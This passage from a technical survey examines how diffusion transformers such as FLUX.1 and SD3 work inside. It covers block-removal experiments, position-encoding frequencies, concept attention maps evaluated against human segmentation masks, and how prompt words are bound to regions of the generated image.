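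The repetition follows from the formula for a single pair. After a full turn the angle is the same as at distance zero, so in a picture longer than one turn, that pair gives two distant places the same angle. Zhao and colleagues tested this by varying the height of the picture, and repetition appeared only when the height exceeded the length of the turn. This is stronger evidence for the role of a particular channel than example attention maps, because the formula predicts where the failure should begin. In *HRDiT*, Xue, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that at 4096 by 4096, FLUX.1 can no longer distinguish all pairs of positions.

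Zhao and colleagues find that slow pairs hardly matter, while Mikaeili and colleagues treat them as important, but their experiments changed different things. Slowing a pair that turns only 3° across the image barely alters its angle, whereas lengthening its query or key gives more weight to its content comparison, which can redirect attention.

*SEGA* (Rajabi, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) changes this second quantity. Larger pictures also spread attention over more tokens, and the usual remedy multiplies all scores by one factor. When Rajabi and colleagues strengthened only the slow channels, only the fast ones, or all of them equally, each choice damaged either structure or detail. SEGA measures how much coarse and fine detail the latent contains at each step and strengthens the channels that correspond to the weaker parts. For FLUX.1 at 4096 by 4096, this improved FID from 162.9 with a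 fixed factor to 150.1 and raised ImageReward from 0.66 to 1.26.

The right balance also changes during sampling. *DyPE* (2025) reports that coarse content settles earlier than fine detail, and it adjusts FLUX's position encoding from step to step to match.

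## Removing blocks: which parts of the network the image depends on

Removing a whole block and measuring how much the image changes is a blunter experiment than altering the block's position encoding. Removal is easy because each block only adds updates to the tokens in the residual stream. Bypassing block $\ell$ means dropping its attention and MLP updates, or equivalently setting its gates to zero, so that $x^{\ell+1}=x^{\ell}$. The next block then receives the same text and image tokens that block $\ell$ would have received.

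### Ten vital blocks

Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Flow*, bypassed each of the 57 blocks of FLUX.1 [dev] in turn. ChatGPT wrote 64 prompts, each centred on one main object. For every prompt they generated one image with the full model and one with each block missing, always from the same seed. They compared the images with DINOv2, an image encoder whose features reflect content more than individual pixels, and defined

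$$\text{vitality}(\ell)=1-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{s,p} d\big(M_{\text{full}}(s,p),\,M_{-\ell}(s,p)\big).$$

Here $M_{\text{full}}(s,p)$ is the full model's image for seed $s$ and prompt $p$, $M_{-\ell}(s,p)$ is the image without block $\ell$, and $k=64$. The function $d$ measures similarity, although the letter usually stands for a distance, so vitality is one minus the mean similarity. A block has a vitality of 0.05 if the images generated without it have an average similarity of 0.95 to the originals.

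The ten most vital blocks are 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54 and 56. They fail in different ways:

| Block removed | Effect on the image |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing but noise |
| 18 | Different overall structure, and subjects lose their identity |
| 56 | Different texture and fine detail |
| 5 or 52 (not vital) | Minor changes |

The blocks labeled "vital" vary widely in how much the image depends on them. Similarity fell almost to zero for the first few blocks but stayed at roughly 0.8 or higher for most of the others, so the cutoff between the tenth and eleventh blocks is somewhat arbitrary. The list also depends on the metric. When Avrahami and colleagues repeated the ranking with CLIP and with LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, eight of the ten blocks stayed on the list. Blocks 25 and 28 dropped out, replaced by 3 and 4 under CLIP and by 4 and 6 under LPIPS.

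General influence does not explain the division between position-dependent and content-dependent blocks in Wei and colleagues' position-encoding experiments. Three of the seven position-dependent blocks are on the list of vital blocks, a similar share to the five of 13 content-dependent ones. Block 0 is vital even though it hardly reacted to changed positions, but its MLP may be the part that matters.

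Avrahami and colleagues used the vital blocks for editing. In these blocks, the edited picture's image tokens use the source's keys and values, as in Wei and colleagues' recipes, while the text tokens keep the new prompt. Using the source's keys and values in all 57 blocks mostly copied the source and ignored the edit. Using them only in the 47 non-vital blocks preserved much less of the source than using them in the ten vital ones, which is good evidence that the list of vital blocks reflects more than sensitivity to damage.

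Attention maps suggest a reason. In an edit that put an avocado in a man's hand, image tokens in the area to be changed attended strongly to "avocado" in the vital blocks, but mostly to the image in the other blocks. This is one example, but it fits the overall results. A vision-language model judged that 62 percent of the edits changed only what the prompt asked for, compared with 47 percent for the best of five earlier methods. Two of the earlier methods followed the prompt slightly more often, the better of them in 88 percent of cases, compared with 83 percent for the vital-block edits. Block 2 was unnecessary for editing, and leaving out a fifth of the vital blocks made little difference, but leaving out more led to unwanted changes in faces and backgrounds.

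### Removing a block or removing its text

Under a similarity score, a block seems important whenever changing it alters the image, even if the image improves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TexTailor*, also checked whether the image still matched the prompt, by having a vision-language model answer questions about it. Working on one block at a time, they removed the block, set its text tokens to zero, or doubled its text tokens. They used 633 prompts about colours, shapes and spatial relations, with five seeds each, on SD3.5-Large, FLUX.1 [dev] and Qwen-Image.

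Removing a block did the most harm near the beginning (blocks 0 to 5) and near the end of the network. Most blocks in between mattered little, but block 18 in FLUX.1 and block 35 of 38 in SD3.5-Large were clear exceptions. Zeroing the text did more harm than removing the block, especially in the first 20 or so blocks. Qwen-Image was the most robust and depended mainly on its first and last few blocks.

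Zeroing the text at a block does more damage than bypassing the block because a bypassed block passes the text tokens on unchanged, so the next block can still use the prompt. Zeroing erases the prompt from the residual stream. If nothing restores it, zeroing the text at block 3 of FLUX.1 deprives 54 blocks of the prompt, while zeroing it at block 50 affects only seven. Zeroing the text in early blocks should then do more damage even if all blocks used the text equally. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for Li and colleagues' conclusion that early blocks render the meaning of the prompt and late ones refine details.

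Doubling the text tokens in certain blocks improved the match with the prompt. The obvious explanation is that the text becomes "louder" in attention, but normalisation should prevent this. If the doubling happens before AdaLN,

$$\frac{2x-2\mu}{2\sigma}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},$$

so the block computes the same queries, keys and values as before. What changes is the balance in the residual stream, where everything that later blocks add to the text token now counts for half as much relative to what was already there. Doubling would then help by preserving an earlier state of the prompt. That agrees with *Prompt Reinjection*, in which adding early text features back into later layers also improved the images.

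For their final method, Li and colleagues multiplied the text tokens by 1.5 in four or five evenly spaced blocks. The scores are from T2I-CompBench:

| Model | Blocks | Colour | Shape | Texture | 2D spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-Large | 3, 9, 15, 21 | 0.728 → 0.805 | 0.559 → 0.674 | 0.747 → 0.843 | 0.287 → 0.365 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22 | 0.732 → 0.780 | 0.491 → 0.548 | 0.649 → 0.698 | 0.294 → 0.328 |
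| Qwen-Image | 3, 9, 15, 21, 27 | 0.855 → 0.868 | 0.636 → 0.635 | 0.765 → 0.780 | 0.397 → 0.456 |

The overall GenEval score rose from 66.4 to 71.6 percent for SD3.5-Large and from 65.4 to 68.3 percent for FLUX.1. Predicted image quality barely changed for FLUX.1 and fell slightly for SD3.5-Large.

The choice of blocks explains only part of the gain. Strengthening the text in five random blocks of FLUX.1 raised the colour score to 0.762 and the shape score to 0.507, about 60 percent of the colour improvement and 30 percent of the shape improvement achieved with the five chosen blocks. Strengthening it in all blocks ruined the images, with a colour score of 0.236. This is expected if the factor stays in the residual stream, since $1.5^5$ is about 8 but $1.5^{57}$ is about 10 billion. Only two of the five chosen blocks, 2 and 17, are on the vital list, so the blocks where stronger text helps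 are mostly not the ones whose removal does the most damage.

### Importance and depth

Avrahami and colleagues found no simple relationship between vitality and depth, while Li and colleagues found that the first and last blocks matter most, but these results are closer than they sound. Of the ten vital blocks, three are at the beginning, three are among the last four, and two are at the boundary between double-stream and single-stream blocks. The other two, 25 and 28, drop out of the vital set when vitality is measured with CLIP and LPIPS. In FLUX.1, importance is high at both ends and low in between, except for a peak around block 18.

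Other work supports the view that the middle blocks matter less. *NanoFLUX* (2026) compared the input and output of each block in a compressed version of FLUX.1 [schnell] and found a long run of single-stream blocks that hardly changed their tokens. Merging 15 of them into one left the model's scores comparable to those of the original. Li and colleagues removed blocks 30, 40 and 50 of FLUX.1 [dev] and skipped some guidance steps to save time, with almost no loss in predicted quality.

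The pattern does not hold in every model. Avrahami and colleagues found that the vital blocks in the medium version of SD3, which has 24 blocks, were 0, 7, 8 and 9, with none near the end. *QK-Edit* (2026) reports that skipping the 22nd single-stream block in the video model HunyuanVideo made no visible difference, while skipping others changed the video considerably.

Early blocks may handle structure and late ones detail. The failures caused by removing blocks 18 and 56 fit this idea, as do tests on SD3.5 Large Turbo in *HierarchicalPrune* (2025), which removed three blocks at a time from different depths. Both rely on a small number of example images. Part of the pattern also has a simpler explanation. A change in the last block can't spread through later blocks, so it can hardly rearrange the picture within that denoising step.

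### Why block 18?

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, measured the length of the residual stream vectors across FLUX.1 and found that the text tokens' vectors suddenly become much longer at block 18, the last double-stream block. They suggest that this increase may mark a separate stage of processing.

Every block normalises its input, so a longer vector does not automatically get more attention, but it is harder to change. An update of length 1 at right angles to a token of length 5 turns the token by 11°, while the same update turns a token of length 50 by 1°. The jump could therefore largely set the text representation before the single-stream blocks begin.

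The damage has two possible explanations. Block 18 may add something important to the picture, such as its overall layout. Or it may mainly convert the text into the form that the single-stream blocks were trained to use, so that removing it gives them unfamiliar input. Bypassing only the text half of the block, or bypassing all of it and then restoring the usual length of the text tokens, would help to distinguish these explanations. The second cannot explain every such peak, since SD3.5-Large has no single-stream blocks and still depends heavily on block 35.

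Block 18's output does not seem uniquely informative either. *DiFuse* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to improve spatial reasoning in UniWorld-V1, a model that both interprets and generates images, by feeding activations from its image branch into its language model. Average scores on spatial tests were 72.1 using activations from block 17, 73.1 from block 18, 73.2 from block 28 and 73.1 from block 53.

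### Blocks and attributes

It would be convenient if particular blocks controlled particular attributes. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2026), in *Breaking the Lock-in*, found some signs of this while trying to make images from the same prompt more varied. They did not remove blocks. In the early timesteps, they took the average $\mu$ of all image tokens after one block and weakened it:

$$\hat h=\alpha\mu+(h-\mu),\qquad 0<\alpha<1.$$

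Weakening the average of the image tokens reduces what they have in common but keeps the differences between them. In SD3, this average is nearly the same for every seed at the start of generation. A vision-language model rated how the pictures changed after the average was weakened. In SD3.5, weakening it in blocks 1 to 3 mostly changed colour. In block 0 it often changed the size of the subject, and in block 14 it tended to make textures coarser.

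Some blocks in FLUX.1 [dev] were also linked to particular changes, mainly in texture and colour, but their numbers did not match those in SD3.5. This is expected because the training loss does not assign tasks to particular blocks, so their roles can differ between models with different designs and training data. An editing method that targets "the colour block" therefore needs to be checked again for every model.

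Even within one model, the ranking of blocks depends on the attribute, and a single vitality score averages over these differences. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) estimated how much each block contributed to selected properties of an image. Block 14 contributed most to the colour of a door at all three timesteps examined. Block 0 became more important for rendering style and colour saturation over time, and overtook block 14 by step 21.

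### What a removal can establish

Other blocks can compensate for a missing one, so finding 47 non-vital blocks does not mean that all 47 could be removed at once. If two neighbouring blocks make the same correction to a face, removing either one changes little, but removing both spoils the face. The damage also depends on which layers are removed together. *Pluggable Pruning with Contiguous Layer Distillation for Diffusion Transformers* (2025) reports that removing adjacent layers does less harm than removing scattered or random ones.

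High vitality is ambiguous too, because removing a block gives the later blocks inputs unlike those they were trained on. Removing block 0 yields pure noise, which shows that the network needs block 0 to produce an image but reveals almost nothing about what that block computes.

In *Importance-Aware Low-Rank Distillation of Diffusion Transformers*, Zavadski, Heid and colleagues (2026) kept every block of FLUX.1 [dev] but replaced its weight matrices with simpler approximations that had 60 percent fewer parameters. Compressing a block did less harm than removing it. They concluded that the redundancy is spread across the whole network's weights rather than concentrated in a few dispensable blocks. Compressing some blocks changed a subject's pose or appearance without making the picture worse, so they ranked blocks by comparing whole sets of images, which measures lost quality rather than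 change alone.

In *Calibri*, Tokhchukov, Mirzoeva and colleagues (2026) made the same distinction by directly repeating the bypass test. They used FLUX.1, 64 prompts and five seeds, but scored the results with ImageReward. Removing some blocks improved the score. They then multiplied each block's output by factors from 0 to 1.5, and for every block at least one of the six factors beat the original setting. With six attempts per block, some of these improvements are probably due to chance. A systematic search for the best factor in all 57 blocks raised a different preference score, HPSv3, from 11.41 to 13.29. But the search was optimising HPSv3, and ImageReward rose only from 1.15 to 1.17. In a larger survey of a calibrated FLUX.1, people preferred its images in 52 percent of comparisons and the original's in 41 percent.

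None of these tests alone shows that a block is specialised. If removing a block spoils the colours, the block may handle colour, or it may do something that every attribute requires. Evidence of specialisation would be a pair of blocks, one whose removal harms colour but not shape and another with the reverse effect. Li and colleagues measured colour, shape and spatial relations separately and found similar curves for all three. Removing whole blocks from FLUX.1 and SD3.5-Large therefore shows that the image clearly needs some of them, but gives little sign that different blocks handle different attributes.

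## Concept maps and the blocks that ground words in the image

Removing a block shows how much the picture depends on it, but not which word affects which part of the picture. For U-Nets, researchers usually studied this with cross-attention maps, and the standard method, DAAM, averages one word's maps over heads and timesteps. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, write it as

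$$\text{DAAM}(w)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}A_{t,h}(w),$$

where $A_{t,h}(w)$ is the attention that each image position gives to word $w$ in head $h$ at timestep $t$. For "dog", the map should be bright on the dog and dark elsewhere.

Mapping words to image regions is harder in an MM-DiT because its text tokens change in every block. Maps also exist only for words in the prompt, and adding "sky" just to get its map could change the picture. Helbling and colleagues' ConceptAttention avoids changing the picture by adding tokens that attend to the image without affecting it.

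### ConceptAttention step by step

The user picks a few concept words, such as "cat" and "sky", each of which must be a single T5 token. The method then runs alongside the normal computation in FLUX.1's double-stream blocks:

1. T5 turns each word into a vector, which is the starting state of a concept token.
2. In every block, the text stream's weights turn the concept tokens into queries $q_c$, keys $k_c$ and values $v_c$.
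3. Each concept token attends to all the image tokens and all the concept tokens:

$$o_c=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_c\,[k_{\text{img}};k_{\text{con}}]^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)[v_{\text{img}};v_{\text{con}}]$$

4. Image and prompt tokens attend only to each other, exactly as they would without the concepts, so the picture stays the same.
5. The text stream's output layer, gates and MLP process $o_c$, and the result goes into the concept token's own residual stream, ready for the next block.
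6. For each image token $i$, the method takes the dot product of its attention output $o_i$ with that of every concept and applies a softmax across the concepts:

$$m_{ic}=\frac{e^{\,o_i\cdot o_c}}{\sum_{c'}e^{\,o_i\cdot o_{c'}}}$$

The final map for a concept is the average of $m_{ic}$ over several blocks.

Take a picture with three patches that show a cat's head, the edge of its ear and the sky, and let every vector have two numbers. The patches have the values (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and the concepts "cat" and "sky" have the values (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose "cat" gives these five tokens, in this order, the attention weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Its attention output is

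$$0.5\,(2,0)+0.2\,(1,1)+0.1\,(0,2)+0.1\,(1,0)+0.1\,(0,1)=(1.3,\;0.5).$$

If "sky" has the same weights with the first and third exchanged, its output is (0.5, 1.3). The last step compares these two vectors with the patches' own attention outputs:

| Patch | Attention output | Dot product with "cat" | Dot product with "sky" | Map for "cat" | Map for "sky" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | (2, 0) | 2.60 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
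| Edge of the ear | (1.2, 0.8) | 1.96 | 1.64 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Sky | (0, 2) | 1.00 | 2.60 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

The maps compare the attention outputs of two tokens, not how well the query of one matches the key of the other. This probably helps at places like the cat's ear. The ear patch and the word "cat" may match poorly, but if both attend to the rest of the cat, their outputs will be similar.

### Scores against human masks

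Helbling and colleagues tested the maps on real photographs with hand-outlined objects. They compressed each photograph into a latent, added noise, ran FLUX.1 [schnell] on it and averaged the maps from the last ten double-stream blocks. They counted every patch above the map's mean as part of the object. The concept list contained the class known to be in the photograph and a few fixed background words, such as "grass" and "sky".

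FLUX.1 has 19 double-stream blocks, not the 18 their paper reports, so the last ten are blocks 9 to 18, counting from 0. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) used those ten when they reran the method in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*.

The main score is mIoU (mean intersection over union), which is the area shared by the predicted and human masks divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes. Two masks of 100 patches each that share 80 have an IoU of 80/120, or 67 percent. A second score, mAP (mean average precision), measures how well the map ranks object patches above the others, without a threshold. ImageNet-Segmentation has 4,276 photographs, most with one central object, while some Pascal VOC photographs contain several classes.

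| Method | Model | ImageNet-Segmentation, mIoU | ImageNet-Segmentation, mAP | Pascal VOC, one class, mIoU | Pascal VOC, several classes, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | FLUX.1 [schnell] | 71.04 | 90.45 | 76.45 | 51.39 |
| Self-attention | DINO | 69.44 | 86.12 | 64.33 | – |
| DAAM | SDXL | 64.56 | 88.79 | 55.95 | 10.97 |
| Raw cross-attention | FLUX.1 [schnell] | 59.90 | 87.23 | 54.77 | 27.04 |
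| DAAM | Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.62 | 78.01 | 45.01 | – |

ConceptAttention had the highest mIoU on ImageNet-Segmentation, ahead of 15 other methods in the conference version of Helbling and colleagues' paper. But this dataset is a poor test of whether a map is specific to a particular word. DINO, an image encoder that receives no word, comes within 1.6 points because finding the main object is usually enough. Photographs with several classes are a better test, and ConceptAttention's lead is much larger on them.

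The margins over the other diffusion maps deserve some caution too. ConceptAttention leads DAAM on SDXL by only 1.7 points in mAP, so part of its mIoU advantage may come from thresholding at the mean, which may suit its maps better. Scores also depend heavily on implementation. Bilgiç and colleagues measured 65.71 mIoU for DAAM with Stable Diffusion 2 on the same dataset, 18 points above the figure in the table.

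The raw cross-attention baseline is also at a disadvantage because Helbling and colleagues define it with text queries and image keys (T2I). Shin and colleagues had found that the opposite direction, I2T, outlines objects more accurately in most blocks of FLUX.1. The 11-point gap between ConceptAttention and raw cross-attention therefore doesn't show that attention outputs beat the best available attention weights by that much.

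The ablations are more controlled because they change one part of the method at a time. All of these scores are for ImageNet-Segmentation:

| Vectors compared | mIoU without the final softmax | mIoU with it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | 49.91 | 59.90 |
| Values | 29.81 | 29.68 |
| Attention outputs | 64.95 | 71.04 |

| Concept tokens attend to | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.72 |
| Other concepts only | 34.85 |
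| Image tokens only | 61.96 |
| Image tokens and concepts | 71.04 |

The maps work because the concept tokens attend to the image. A concept token that has only passed through the text weights is nearly useless for finding the object. Letting concepts also attend to each other adds another nine points, which is harder to explain. Helbling and colleagues suspect that this pushes the concepts apart, which would make them easier to distinguish, but this remains a hypothesis.

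Deeper double-stream blocks gave better masks, and combining all the blocks worked better than using any single one. Masks were best with noise around the middle of the schedule, at timestep 500 of 1,000, rather than with no noise. This makes some sense because the network is trained to remove noise, and a clean image has little to remove.

### The map depends on the list of words

We can add the concept "dog" to the toy example, giving it an attention output of (1.2, 0.5), close to that of "cat", and leaving the other vectors unchanged. Its dot product with the head patch is then 2.4. The map value for "cat" on that patch drops from 0.83 to 0.49, and "dog" gets 0.41, although the picture has not changed and contains no dog. In the real method, the new word would also change the other concept tokens, because they attend to it.

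Baniecki and colleagues measured this effect on FLUX.1 [schnell] by listing all 20 Pascal VOC classes at once. On photographs with a single class, ConceptAttention's mIoU was 64.5, compared with 76.45 in the original test, though the two setups also differ in other ways, including the prompt. To correct for the effect, they use the Shapley value, a game theory formula that averages a player's contribution over all possible teams. Here the players are the concept words, and a word's score is its average map value over all the lists that contain it. In the toy example, with "sky" as a fixed background word, "cat" scores 0.83 without "dog" and 0.49 with it, so its average is 0.66.

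The network has to run only once, since a different list changes only the final softmax. (The method keeps the concept tokens from the full list, so it does not undo their influence on each other.) With 20 classes listed, the results were:

| Photographs | ConceptAttention, accuracy | With Shapley averaging, accuracy | ConceptAttention, mIoU | With Shapley averaging, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, one class | 83.2 | 90.3 | 64.5 | 76.8 |
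| Pascal VOC, several classes | 61.2 | 80.3 | 47.6 | 55.3 |
| MS COCO, one class | 85.2 | 88.9 | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| MS COCO, several classes | 57.2 | 70.6 | 35.0 | 39.0 |

The gain probably has little to do with telling a cat from a dog. If "cat" has a larger dot product than "dog" at a patch, it scores higher on every list that contains both, and also when one replaces the other on an otherwise identical list. Its Shapley value is therefore always higher. The improvement with several classes must come either from how object words now compare with the five fixed background words or from a technical change, since Baniecki and colleagues average the dot products over blocks before the softmax rather than after it. Their accuracy metric counts only pixels that belong to an object, so it does not penalise a map for spilling into the background. mIoU, which does penalise this, rose less.

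A more basic problem is that a map may light up for an object that isn't there. Bilgiç and colleagues trace this to the similarity of word vectors. Let $a_A$ be the vector for an object in the picture and $a_B$ the vector for an absent one, both of length 1 and at an angle $\theta$. If the map $V$ is linear in the word vector, then

$$a_B=\cos\theta\;a_A+a_{B\perp A}\quad\Rightarrow\quad V_B=\cos\theta\;V_A+V_{B\perp A}.$$

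The map for the absent object contains a weaker copy of the map for the object that is present. Across pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, the cosine similarity $\cos\theta$ averaged 0.59 and was never below 0.09.

The derivation is only approximate for DAAM, because attention weights go through a softmax, but the effect is large. On Stable Diffusion 2, DAAM scored 65.71 mIoU when the word named the object in the photograph and 59.49 when it named something absent. A reader often could not tell from the mask alone which word had produced it. Bilgiç and colleagues correct for this by removing from a word's key whatever it shares with a list of related words. This helped DAAM only a little, raising the first score by 0.63 and lowering the second by 0.46.

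They did not test ConceptAttention, whose final softmax makes the concepts compete. This should help when the right word is on the list, but if the list in the toy example contains "dog" and "sky" without "cat", the cat's head gets a value of 0.80 for "dog".

### The ninth block of SD3

ConceptAttention averages over many blocks. *Seg4Diff* (2025) instead looks for the individual blocks where words and image regions match best. It does this mainly in SD3, using 50 prompts and the I2T attention weights.

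Text received a disproportionately large share of the image tokens' attention. The paper says that the I2T part of the matrix is "roughly 40×" smaller than I2I, but the team switched off T5 to save memory, which left 77 text tokens next to 4,096 image tokens, a ratio of $4096/77\approx 53$. With SD3's full 333 text tokens, the ratio would be about 12. If attention were uniform, text would get only 1.8 percent of an image token's attention in the team's setup. The correction makes the finding slightly stronger for that setup, but doesn't show how large the excess is when T5 is on. The finding is consistent with Lv and colleagues' observation that text gets too little attention in joint attention, since they compared it with cross-attention, where text gets all of it.

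Two further measurements single out the ninth block. The first is the average length of the value vectors,

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|v_i\|,$$

computed separately for text and image tokens, since a token's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its weight. In the ninth block, the text values were much longer than the image values, especially when the team left out padding. The second measurement looks at the main directions in which the image tokens' queries, keys and values vary. In most blocks these follow position in the picture, while in the ninth they group the tokens by object.

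*Seg4Diff* calls this block a "semantic grounding expert". It is block 9 or block 8, depending on whether the count starts at 0 or 1, and both are among the four vital blocks that Avrahami and colleagues found in SD3 Medium. SD3.5 peaks at the same block. In FLUX.1 [dev], the strongest layers were 12 and 17, both within the range that ConceptAttention averages over.

To turn the attention into masks, the team ran SD3 on noised photographs with a prompt that simply listed the classes present, such as "car mountain sky water". They averaged the I2T weights of one block over its heads and assigned every position to the class with the highest weight. The ninth block gave the best masks. The mIoU scores exclude background:

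| Dataset | Seg4Diff on SD3 | Seg4Diff on SD3.5 | Seg4Diff on FLUX.1 [dev] | iSeg on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CorrCLIP on CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 89.2 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 82.9 | 91.8 |
| COCO-Object | 62.0 | 57.8 | 50.6 | 57.3 | 52.7 |
| Pascal Context | 49.0 | 43.4 | 38.2 | 39.2 | 47.9 |
| ADE20K | 34.2 | 30.7 | 23.9 | 24.2 | 28.8 |
| Cityscapes | 26.5 | 23.8 | 17.1 | 24.8 | 49.9 |

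SD3's scores are impressive for the raw attention of a single block, but SD3 is given the classes to look for in its prompt, whereas CorrCLIP has to choose from the dataset's whole list. The scores also don't measure how well a model turns prompts into pictures. SD3.5 scores below its predecessor, SD3, on every dataset, and FLUX.1 [dev] scores below an old U-Net on four of the five, partly because iSeg refines the U-Net's maps.

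Within the ninth block, different heads covered different parts of an object, such as a bear's ears or its legs, and only their average covered the whole animal. Some heads contribute nothing useful. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) reports that averaging only the heads most relevant to a concept produces better masks than DAAM does.

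With an empty prompt, SD3's 77 text positions contain only a start token, an end token and 75 padding tokens. Surprisingly, individual padding tokens still attracted attention from separate, coherent regions of the picture. The team merged similar maps and matched the resulting masks to the human ones. This method beat DiffCut, which is based on a U-Net, on three of six datasets. It scored 44.9 to DiffCut's 42.4 on ADE20K, for example, but 54.9 to DiffCut's 62.0 on Pascal VOC.

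So a token doesn't need a meaning to produce a clean mask. The image tokens already fall into groups, and any text token whose key happens to match one group will appear to outline an object. A clean map for "dog" is therefore weaker evidence that the word "dog" caused what appears there.

### Do the maps explain generation?

Nothing in the network uses ConceptAttention's concept tokens as input, so they cannot have caused any part of the picture. "Sky" gets a map even if the prompt never mentions it. The method works like a probe that needs no training. It shows that the image tokens' attention outputs contain information about what is where, in a form that can be matched to concepts using the text weights, but it does not show that later blocks use that information.

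Agreement with human masks cannot show that either. The benchmark images are photographs, so no prompt produced the objects in them. A human mask also marks where an object is visible, which may differ from where its name has an effect. In a generated picture, "dog" could also produce a shadow and a lead, and affect where a child is looking. A map that correctly included all of these would lose points. Words such as "night" have no outline, and motion words in video models needed a separate method, which *Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps* develops.

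The blur test in *Seg4Diff* comes closer to causal evidence because it changes the attention while SD3 generates a picture. After the softmax, the team blurred the I2T weights of one block along the list of text tokens. The blur spreads each weight almost evenly over five adjacent tokens, so a weight of 0.10 on "bear" with zero on its neighbours becomes about 0.02 on each of the five. Every image token still gives the same total attention to text, but that attention is no longer concentrated on a particular word.

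In the examples, blurring the ninth block produced pictures unrelated to the prompt, while blurring other blocks mostly caused minor damage. Blurring the ninth block also noticeably reduced similarity to the original pictures. Blurring is a more specific test than removing the block because it keeps the MLP, the attention among image tokens and the overall amount of text attention. The result shows that SD3 relies on how image tokens distribute attention among words in this block.

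But the test has a weakness that follows from the value norms. If blurring changes the weights from $a_{ij}$ to $a'_{ij}$, it changes the attention output of image token $i$ by

$$\Delta o_i=\sum_{j\in\text{text}}(a'_{ij}-a_{ij})\,v_j.$$

The same change in the weights therefore has a larger effect where the text values are long, and the ninth block was singled out partly because its text values are long. The damage could come from the size of the disturbance as much as from a special role in linking words to regions. Scaling the blur so that $\Delta o_i$ has the same length in every block would separate these two explanations.

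The team also used the blurred run to guide generation. At each step they computed the normal prediction $v$ and the prediction $\hat v$ with blurred attention, and moved away from the latter:

$$\tilde v=v+s\,(v-\hat v)$$

This visibly improved the example pictures. It supports the view that the ninth block's text attention matters for image quality, though it doesn't show what the block contributes.

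The blur mixes words rather than places, so it doesn't test whether a word's map explains where the object appears. If the map for "dog" does explain this, cutting the attention to "dog" at bright patches should change the picture more than cutting it at dark ones. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) made a comparable check on medical vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The researchers covered parts of an image one at a time, recorded how much each part mattered to the answer, and compared the results with the attention map. The correlation was between −0.17 and −0.05 on one dataset and about 0.06 on another. These models do not generate images, so the results are weak evidence about FLUX.1 or SD3, but they show that a plausible attention map can be almost unrelated to what drives the output.

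Fine-tuning is another way to test whether poor maps cause poor pictures. If they do, training a model to produce better maps should improve its pictures. *Seg4Diff* trained LoRA corrections for SD3 on 10,000 images with human or automatic masks, using the usual loss plus a second one that pulled the ninth block's I2T maps towards the masks. Training on COCO images raised mIoU on four of the five datasets, by 0.6 to 2.2 points.

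The pictures improved very little. The CLIP score rose from 26.06 to 26.23 on COCO captions and from 27.03 to 27.04 on user-written prompts. On T2I-CompBench++, the texture score rose from 0.720 to 0.726, but the score for two-dimensional spatial relations fell from 0.244 to 0.230. The comparison is with the model before fine-tuning, not with one fine-tuned on the same images without the mask loss, so even the small gains may come from the additional training rather than from the better maps.

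## Objects, attributes and relations: how prompts are bound to the picture

An image model that draws cubes and balls well can still fail on "a red cube to the left of a blue ball". It may leave out the ball, swap the colours or put the ball on the left. To follow the prompt, it has to bind each word to the correct part of the picture and to the other words it belongs with.

Newer models are much better at putting objects in the requested positions. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports scores on GenEval's position test of 0.22 for FLUX.1 [dev], 0.34 for SD3.5-Large, 0.76 for Qwen-Image and 0.85 for its own model. Prompts with several requirements remain hard for open models. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), accuracy on prompts that include a spatial requirement was 85.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, 16.3 percent for FLUX.2 [dev] and 2.6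 percent for FLUX.1 [dev]. The two FLUX models did about as badly on equally complex prompts without a spatial requirement, so their main problem there is meeting all the requirements at once.

In the U-Net era, researchers mostly treated such failures as errors in cross-attention and corrected them during sampling. Attend-and-Excite (2023) finds the subject word with the weakest attention map and changes the latent to strengthen it:

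$$L=\max_s\big(1-\max_i A_i(s)\big),\qquad z_t'=z_t-\alpha\,\nabla_{z_t}L,$$

where $A_i(s)$ is the attention that image position $i$ gives to word $s$. SynGen uses the grammar of the prompt to pull the maps for "red" and "cube" together and push them away from the map for "ball". Divide and Bind rewards maps with strong local contrasts and makes an attribute's map match its object's. *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (2026) notes that remedies for leakage between objects generally treat it as a failure of attention routing.

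### Similar subjects in SD3

These methods assume that each word has one reliable attention map. In SD3, a word has many maps, and they can disagree. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing MMDiT-Based Text-to-Image Models for Similar Subject Generation*, studied the 2-billion-parameter SD3 on prompts that name similar things. They averaged the I2T and T2I weights to get a map for each subject word, separately for its CLIP and T5 tokens. By the fifth of 28 steps, the maps already revealed three kinds of ambiguity:

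- Blocks can disagree. SD3 tells a frog from a bench from the fifth block onwards. With a bear and a panda, the fifth to eighth blocks still confused the two, and only the ninth to twelfth separated them. By then the earlier blocks had already added the wrong content to the image tokens, and the picture showed two pandas.
- Text encoders can disagree. For "a cat and a dog", the CLIP tokens and the T5 tokens pointed to different places for the same animal.
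- Meanings can be too close. For a duck and a goose, the encoders agreed, but both words attracted attention from the same region.

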